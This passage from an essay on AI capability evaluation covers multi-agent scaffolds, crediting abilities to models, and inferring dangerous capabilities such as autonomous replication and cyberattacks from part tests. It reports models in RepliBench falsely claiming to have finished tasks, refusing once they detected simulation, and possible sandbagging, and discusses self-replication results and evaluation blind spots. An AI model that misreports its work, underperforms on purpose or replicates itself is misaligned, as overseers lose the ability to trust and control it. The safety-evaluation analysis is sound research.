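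Splitting a task between prompts usually takes more computation, which might improve results even without the split. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving a single run and five multi-agent systems the same limit on reasoning tokens. Each multi-agent system consisted of several runs that had their own prompts and exchanged messages. The questions required combining several facts. At 1,000 tokens, the single run averaged 41.8%, while a system in which a planner divided the question among successive workers averaged 37.9%. Most of the multi-agent systems did better than the single run at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

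Tran and Kiela offer a proof that a single run can do at least as well as several workers if it makes the best possible use of its information. Suppose one worker sends a message based on some information to a second worker, who answers. A single run with all the information could write the same message to itself and then answer as the second worker would. Real models don't always make the best use of their information. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the planner and its workers did better than the single run.

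The proof doesn't settle what the travel agency should do, because it compares the information available to the two systems and assumes that a single run can use its information in any way a separate worker could. That assumption fails when prompts conflict, since a run under p can't summarize as well as a run under q. Questions that combine facts also don't obviously need conflicting prompts, so the experiment probably measures the drawbacks of splitting without much of the benefit the agency hopes for.

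Whether dividing work among agents helps depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and system with matched computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a system with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent in relative terms. On planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent system did worse, by a relative 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues also estimate that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. They kept the task prompts identical across systems, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out any gain from specialized prompts.

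*PACE* (2026) pools several hundred comparisons of multi-agent systems with other methods. The multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single pass, though they scored higher in 37% of cases. Compared with methods that sample several answers from one model, they scored 5.1 points lower on average and higher in 24% of cases. Half of the single-pass comparisons come from one study, and the average deficit against a single pass falls to 1.0 point when every study is weighted equally. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Luna. General-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two programming benchmarks, apparently because splitting the work separated steps that depended on each other.

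*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mathematically models the trade-off between the accuracy a model loses when its record is long and the information lost in a hand-off. In the simplest version, where each agent does one step, splitting the task reduces errors once a long record would add more errors than one hand-off. If a fresh run fails 1% of the time and a hand-off causes another 2% of steps to fail, splitting helps only when the long record would push the failure rate above 3%. A model that handles long records well may never reach that point, however long the task. To apply this to the agency, one would have to add the errors caused by using a poor prompt to those caused by the long record.

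### Models that brief their own subagents

The agency's programmers decided in advance how to divide a booking. In many recent systems, one run of a model, the orchestrator, divides the task and writes instructions for other runs, its subagents. The orchestrator therefore has to work out what each subagent's instructions must include.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) has models build AI applications for a client. It examines 292 of these builds to see whether the orchestrator passed on the format of attached files and the names of the fields that the application had to return. Subagents saw only what the orchestrator wrote to them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had a required field name but left it out of every instruction in 4 of 18 builds. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never omitted one. The samples are small, but stronger models seem to be better at briefing subagents.

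Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that told a subagent to get figures on economic growth from the World Bank's website. The subagent couldn't retrieve them and didn't report the problem, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that when models divide a task, they usually identify where one part needs another's output but overlook shared choices such as names and formats. A single agent would make these choices as it worked, but two subagents may make them differently.

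Small error rates add up over many briefings. If each briefing has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong is about 40%. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tried to estimate the real rate from 1,642 records of multi-agent systems. The attempt only partly succeeded, because the number of briefings hardly varied in three of the systems, making it impossible to tell how much of their failure rate was due to briefing. The paper also notes that a badly briefed subagent usually still returns something usable.

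Training can improve the division of work. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning to write subtasks and prompts for larger models. The model wrote sensible subtasks early in training, but it used strategies such as having one model verify another's work only later. *AOrchestra* (2026) has an orchestrator choose the instructions, context, tools and model for each subagent, and improves these choices either by training the orchestrator or by repeatedly editing its prompt.

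### What has the combined ability?

Suppose the agency's scaffold improves until it gets 90% of bookings right. One could credit the language model, the model together with the scaffold, or the programmer who worked out where to split a booking into subtasks.

Harding and Sharadin's answer depends on what testers hold fixed. On their "fixed point" perspective, the more consistently a scaffold feature stays the same across all evaluations of a model, the more sense it makes to count it as part of the model. When software chains a model's runs in complex ways, they think it appropriate to say that the software has changed the model's architecture and so created a new model. On this view, if the agency's scaffold is always present, the original model and the scaffold together form a new model that can process bookings, while the original model has only the separate abilities.

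But if testers try the language model with many scaffolds, the agency's scaffold is just one set of background conditions. The orthodox analysis then implies that the language model itself can process bookings, because it does so under some conditions. This reverses the verdict on the language model, even though the computer and its replies are the same. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the boundary as a convention. However, "the model can process bookings" is ambiguous until somebody says which convention they are using, and that matters for safety claims.

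Harding and Sharadin discuss the reverse case, in which software takes an ability away. They say that a model behind a perfect filter retains its general ability to produce harmful replies, even though the model and filter together can't produce one. Similarly, it seems natural to say that a scaffold can give a system an ability that the model inside it lacks. The orthodox analysis doesn't allow this if the scaffold counts as a background condition, which is a good reason to count an elaborate, task-specific scaffold as part of the system under test. Otherwise we could credit the model with an ability that comes mostly from the scaffold, much as with the prompting strategy that works out the sum itself.

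They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to write malicious software using a model, whether or not the model can do it alone. Similarly, the agency's programmer can process bookings using the model because she knows where to divide them. Someone without that knowledge might fail with the same model.

The success of the Towers of Hanoi experiment was due in large part to its designers. They supplied the strategy, which was the one the models most often suggested themselves, treated each move as one step, and wrote the software that carried each position into the next prompt. GPT-4.1 mini can make any one of the million moves, but solving the puzzle took the whole system. Small models made about as few errors on single moves as more advanced ones, so splitting the task into single moves mattered more than the choice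 of model.

The case for crediting the model with the combined ability is much stronger when the model divides the work unaided. If it decides where to divide a task, writes a suitable prompt for each part and combines the results, then software that merely starts the runs gives it an opportunity to use that ability, as pen and paper would. Similarly, if a person can do everything on a list by writing it out, doing one job at a time and changing her glasses between jobs, we still say the ability is hers.

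"Unaided" is a matter of degree, though. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) prints its main agent's prompt, which tells the agent to give each subagent a specific subtask, relevant context and the necessary tools, and explains when to revise a subtask. The Conductor also received detailed instructions and examples. This is general advice about delegating, which seems more like teaching someone to plan than planning a particular job for her. The agency's scaffold, by contrast, contains a plan for bookings and would be useless for anything else.

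This suggests a test that none of these works proposes, which is to keep the scaffold the same and give the system tasks its designers didn't have in mind. If the model still divides them well, the ability to divide is probably the model's own. One can also keep the scaffold and swap the model. In *AppSci-Bench*, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same scaffold, with the same advice about delegating, so the difference between them must come from the models if it isn't luck.

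Even then, the orchestrator may depend on other models. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and treats the models that carry out its instructions as part of the environment. If those models are much stronger at the subtasks, the orchestrator can get the work done without being able to do the subtasks itself. But if every subagent is another run of the same model, no other model is doing the work, so it seems right to say that the model can do the combined task when it has software that lets it start new runs.

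## What may an evaluator conclude about a combined capability from tests of its parts?

Evaluators often have scores only for the parts of a task, because testing the whole would cost too much or do harm. They can usually conclude more from failure on one part than from success on all of them. Suppose the travel agency wants to know whether a model can book a train journey across Japan, and the only timetable is in Japanese. If the model can't read the timetable, it can't book the journey. But even if it can read the timetable, choose trains, reserve seats and pay, it may still fail to book the journey, because it may need a different prompt for each part or make a mistake somewhere in most runs.

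On most accounts of "can", someone who can do A and B together can do A. Turned round, this gives the rule for ruling things out:

$$\neg\text{Can}(A) \;\to\; \neg\text{Can}(A \land B)$$

Establishing the whole from its parts would take agglomeration, which fails.

The same asymmetry holds for success rates. Let $s_W(x)$ be the proportion of runs under prompt $x$ in which the model completes the whole task, and $a_W(x)$ the proportion of those same runs in which it gets A right. If nobody can complete the whole without A, then:

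$$s_W(x) \le a_W(x)$$

If a task has ten parts and the model gets each one right in 90% of runs, it completes the whole task in at most 90% of runs. But it might never complete the task, because every run could contain exactly one mistake.

### When failing a part doesn't rule out the whole

If a model fails at A, an evaluator can rule out the combined capability only if the combined task requires A. A model that can't read a Japanese timetable, for example, may still complete the task by finding an English one.

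The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for autonomous replication, which means an AI system making copies of itself that can spread across the internet. Its choice of tests comes from an adapted form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, a hospital loses power only if the mains and the generator both fail, but the generator fails if it has no fuel or if it won't start. Abilities can have the same structure. If a model could do some part of a task in either of two ways, failing at one doesn't show that it can't do that part. To rule out the whole ability, an evaluator has to show that every route to it includes something the model can't do, and somebody may always find a route that isn't on the evaluator's list.

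GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from December 2025, was the first model to solve one simulated network attack, according to its system card (OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards). It did so by a path that the designers hadn't intended. An evaluator who had tested only the steps of the intended path might have found one that the model couldn't do, and wrongly concluded that it couldn't complete the attack.

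Experts may disagree about which parts of a capability are necessary. *RepliBench* tests whether a model can obtain its own weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) leaves this out of its definition of autonomous replication, because somebody else might leak or steal the weights. A model that can't obtain its own weights therefore fails a necessary part under the first definition but not the second.

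Even if a part is necessary for the combined capability, a model may fail the test of that part because the elicitation was poor. In the appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them (train them further on similar tasks), doesn't give them as much computation as possible, and doesn't always try custom scaffolds. Models also avoided some *RepliBench* tasks, which is poor evidence that they couldn't do them. Some claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

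It would be worse if models underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but says its monitoring could have missed some cases.

An evaluator concerned about misuse only has to search for prompts as well as the people who might misuse the model, rather than try every possible prompt. This may be feasible when a company keeps the model on its own computers and can retest it as techniques improve. It is much harder when anyone can download the model, because the evaluator would have to match everyone who will ever work on it.

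The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI ran each simulated network attack 16 times and recorded a failure if no attempt succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 about 19% of the time, so luck may partly explain why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had passed. A 10% success rate would be far too low for the travel agency, but it might be enough to cause concern if the task is dangerous.

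Finally, doing A alone may be harder than doing it as part of the whole. Peter, the pianist, could play the middle of the piece only by playing all of it, and Llama 2 13B capitalized words more reliably when it also had to add one to a number. The test may also use a harder version of A than the whole requires. The best model in the first *RepliBench* results passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but only 9 of the 20 when tested on their hardest variants. If the real task requires only an easier variant, a model that fails the hardest one may still be able to do the real task.

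The institute describes most of its tests as simplified versions of real actions, so they err in the other direction. This makes a success less informative and a failure more informative, because a model that can't do the easy version of a necessary part very probably can't do the real one. An evaluator who hopes to rule out a capability should therefore make the tests of its parts easy, and one who hopes to establish it should make them realistic.

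### Valid and invalid inferences

Some conclusions follow directly from the results, while others need a further assumption:

| Result | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes the whole in 80% of runs | It completes each necessary part in at least 80% of those runs | Yes |
| It gets a necessary part right in 30% of runs of the whole | It completes the whole in at most 30% of those runs | Yes |
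| It fails a part under every prompt tried | It can't do that part | No, though a thorough search makes it likelier |
| It can't do a part under any conditions | It can't do the whole | Only if every route to the whole includes that part |
| It can do each part under some prompt | One prompt works for all the parts | No |
| One prompt works for every part alone | The model can do the whole in one run | No |

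Both conclusions that follow unconditionally are about runs of the whole task. An evaluator who can run the whole task safely should therefore do so, and use tests of the parts mainly to find out why a model fails.

For a harmless task like the agency's bookings, a reasonable procedure would have four steps. (This is a proposal, not an established standard.)

1. Run every candidate prompt on every task, including prompts written for a different task. This produces the full table that most studies lack, and shows whether any prompt reaches the threshold in every column.
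2. Choose the best prompts on one set of items, then score them on another to allow for luck.
3. Run the whole task, scoring each part as well as the complete result. Try several prompts here too, because the best one for the separate parts may not be the best one for the whole.
4. Report the conditions beside each score: the prompt, reasoning setting, scaffold, tools, token limit, number of attempts, and what counted as success.

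Suppose the agency wants to be confident that a prompt gets at least 80% of whole bookings right, and tests it on 100 new bookings. If the true rate were exactly 80%, the chance of 87 or more successes would be just under 5%. So 87 successes would be fairly good evidence that the rate is above 80%, but 82 wouldn't be.

Token limits can change a test's result, but they are easy to leave out of a report. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task. Two recent models still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. The institute said that without the limit, success rates would have been too high to estimate a time horizon.

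### Scores from mixed conditions

Developers usually announce a model with a list of its scores on many benchmarks. If the scores come from different settings, there may be no single system that achieves them all, just as the agency had no prompt that scored both 0.95 on totals and 0.90 on summaries.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra puts three scores close together: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the scaffold that preserves Astra's reasoning, rather than the one that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, which gave 62.7%. The two figures also come from different reasoning settings, so part of the gap could in principle be due to that. ARC Prize's full results make it possible to compare the scaffolds at the same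 setting:

| Reasoning setting | Scaffold that keeps only the model's notes | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffold makes a difference of 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. With reasoning preserved, the reasoning setting hardly matters. With only notes, it matters a great deal, and oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. (ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many actions a model uses, so 62.7% isn't the share of games that it finished.)

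Astra did better with its reasoning preserved at every setting, and the puzzles are the same in both columns, so these results don't show that two tasks need conflicting conditions. To find a conflict, an evaluator would need a second task on which the same scaffold made Astra worse. "Astra gets 99.9%" and "Astra gets 62.7%" are both true, so someone who wants to know how Astra will do in a particular product has to know which scaffold the product resembles.

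Mixed conditions also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ("Harness" is another word for a scaffold.) Sol's score came from the scaffold that keeps only notes. With that same scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about 8 times Sol's score rather than 13 times. That is still a very large improvement, but Sol's scores had tripled with OpenAI's own scaffold, so the mixed comparison credited Astra with some of the scaffold's effect.

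The rule for counting successes may differ too. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a score of 99.2% for Astra on a test of analysing compiled programs, but this counts a success "within four attempts". If Astra had the same chance on every problem and every attempt, a success rate of about 70% per attempt would produce that score, but it might also solve nearly every problem on the first attempt. The difference matters little to someone who can check the answer and try again, but someone who gets one attempt could see a success rate 29 points below the quoted score.

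OpenAI used three scoring rules in GPT-5.2-Codex's security tests. It counted a hacking puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and a network attack as passed if at least one of 16 did. For a test on web applications, it used the success rate of single attempts because it wanted to measure consistency. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would score about 72% under the first rule, 81% under the second and 10% under the third, so it would be a mistake to multiply such scores or even rank them.

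### Safety tests that divide a capability

Evaluators have especially good reason to test a dangerous capability in parts, since they can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it replicates. *RepliBench* tests four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. The AI Security Institute says that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, at least in the way the benchmark's designers have in mind, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate.

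In the first results, from April 2025, the best model "passed" 15 of 20 groups of tasks, meaning that it scored above 50% for succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low threshold for establishing a combined ability, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would meet it. If replication required one success in each of the four areas, and the model had only one attempt at each with a 7% chance of success, its chance of replicating would be about 1 in 40,000. The low threshold does make sense for ruling out an ability, because a model that fails ten times is less likely to have a useful ability than one that fails once.

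According to the institute's later report, two models had average success rates above 60% across 11 of the 20 evaluations by summer 2025, while the best model of early 2023 had scored under 5%. But an average can hide failure on a necessary part of a task. A model that always succeeded on 7 of the 11 evaluations and never on the other 4 would average 64%, yet it couldn't do the whole task if any of those 4 was necessary. The institute reports that models did better on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, than on the later ones, such as keeping copies running. It also notes that real replication would require several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

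A later paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), notes that *RepliBench* never tests its parts in one continuous run, and reports that models have broken into a computer and set up a working copy of themselves there in a single test. This is much better evidence of a combined ability than any set of separate scores. But the combination is narrower than the one in *RepliBench*, because models don't have to raise money or keep the copy running for long. The test shows that models can complete this sequence under its conditions, but not whether they could complete the longer one.

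The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that had become able to find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. The models still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. As with the mathematics problems that models failed even with every intermediate answer, they lacked the ability to combine the parts, and the list of parts did not include that ability.

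### How one developer uses part scores

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI committed to applying these levels to cybersecurity, among other areas, but not to autonomous replication, because it was still working out how to evaluate that.

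According to the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding serious vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate on a large scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI then chose a test for each skill and said that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability in cybersecurity.

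Success on tests of the parts seems clearly insufficient to show a combined capability. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, found that the model succeeded at 79% of its challenges in simulated network attacks, 80% of those in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 49% of those in evading detection. If a longer operation required one success of each kind, and failures were independent, the expected success rate would be about 31%. But the model solved none of a separate set of scenarios with many stages. The comparison is rough because those scenarios didn't consist of the same challenges, but an evaluator who relied on the three scores would have expected a better result.

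The claim that these skills are necessary is more doubtful. Past attacks show which skills human attackers needed, but a model that can make thousands of attempts might need less consistency than a person does. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the High level concerns large-scale operations, in which even an occasional mistake would matter if it formed a pattern. That is a fair answer about consistency, but the tests may not measure the skills well. OpenAI acknowledges that its consistency test covers only web applications, so a model could do badly on it and still be dangerously good at attacking other kinds of software.

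OpenAI acted on Astra before it had reached a firm conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that it did. According to OpenAI, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without step-by-step direction, given suitable tools and access. This claim is about a whole operation carried out with suitable tools, so good scores on separate puzzles would not have been enough to support it.

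OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review at each stage of development and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case is that the model can't do the dangerous task, and *RepliBench* was meant to support this kind. It fails once a model succeeds at every necessary part, because the developer can no longer point to a part that the model can't do. Success at every part doesn't show that the model can do the whole task, but the developer then has to test the whole task or argue that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it.

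### The precautionary reply

The gap between separate and combined abilities may not matter for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model isn't limited to one prompt. She can use a separate prompt for each part, carry the results across herself, and try again when something fails. If the gap doesn't matter, evaluators should treat separate abilities as if they were a combined one.

An evaluator may infer the combined capability from tests of its parts when the user can divide the task, recognize a good result and retry easily. Suppose a task has ten parts and the model has a 50% chance at each, with every attempt independent. In a single run without corrections, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand runs. But if the user can tell whether each part has worked, and lets the model try each one up to five times, she will complete the task about 73% of the time. She can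 also use a separate prompt for each part, so a safety argument that relied on a conflict between the prompts would be very weak.

The reply overstates the risk when those conditions don't hold. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, she can't keep trying, and her chances may be much closer to one in a thousand. If she can't recognize a wrong result, she will pass it on to the next part. She also may not know how to divide the task. A person with enough expertise to divide it, check every result and supply whatever the model can't do may not have needed the model much. OpenAI's framework covers this last point, since one of its criteria for tracking a capability is that the risk should be "net new".

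For misuse, then, it is often right to test the person and the model together. The AI Security Institute asked people with no scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with access to leading models as for those with only the internet. (These are odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have.) Such a study includes users' difficulties in dividing the work and judging the results, which separate scores for the model leave out. But it measures only one part of a longer process, so evaluators still face the problem of drawing conclusions about the whole from a part.

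The reply can also apply to autonomous replication, where the danger is that the model would act without a person to switch its prompts. A model that can write instructions for other runs of itself can do this without one. Evaluators should therefore test the model with a scaffold that lets it start new runs, but give it no plan for the particular task. If it still fails despite serious elicitation, its successes on the separate tasks are much less alarming than they would be if a skilled user were directing the model.

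A developer can also take precautions without claiming that the model has the combined ability. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability. It waited for further tests before saying that the model had one, a claim that the evidence in August didn't yet support. If it had also waited to tighten the controls, a dangerous model might have lacked adequate safeguards for weeks.
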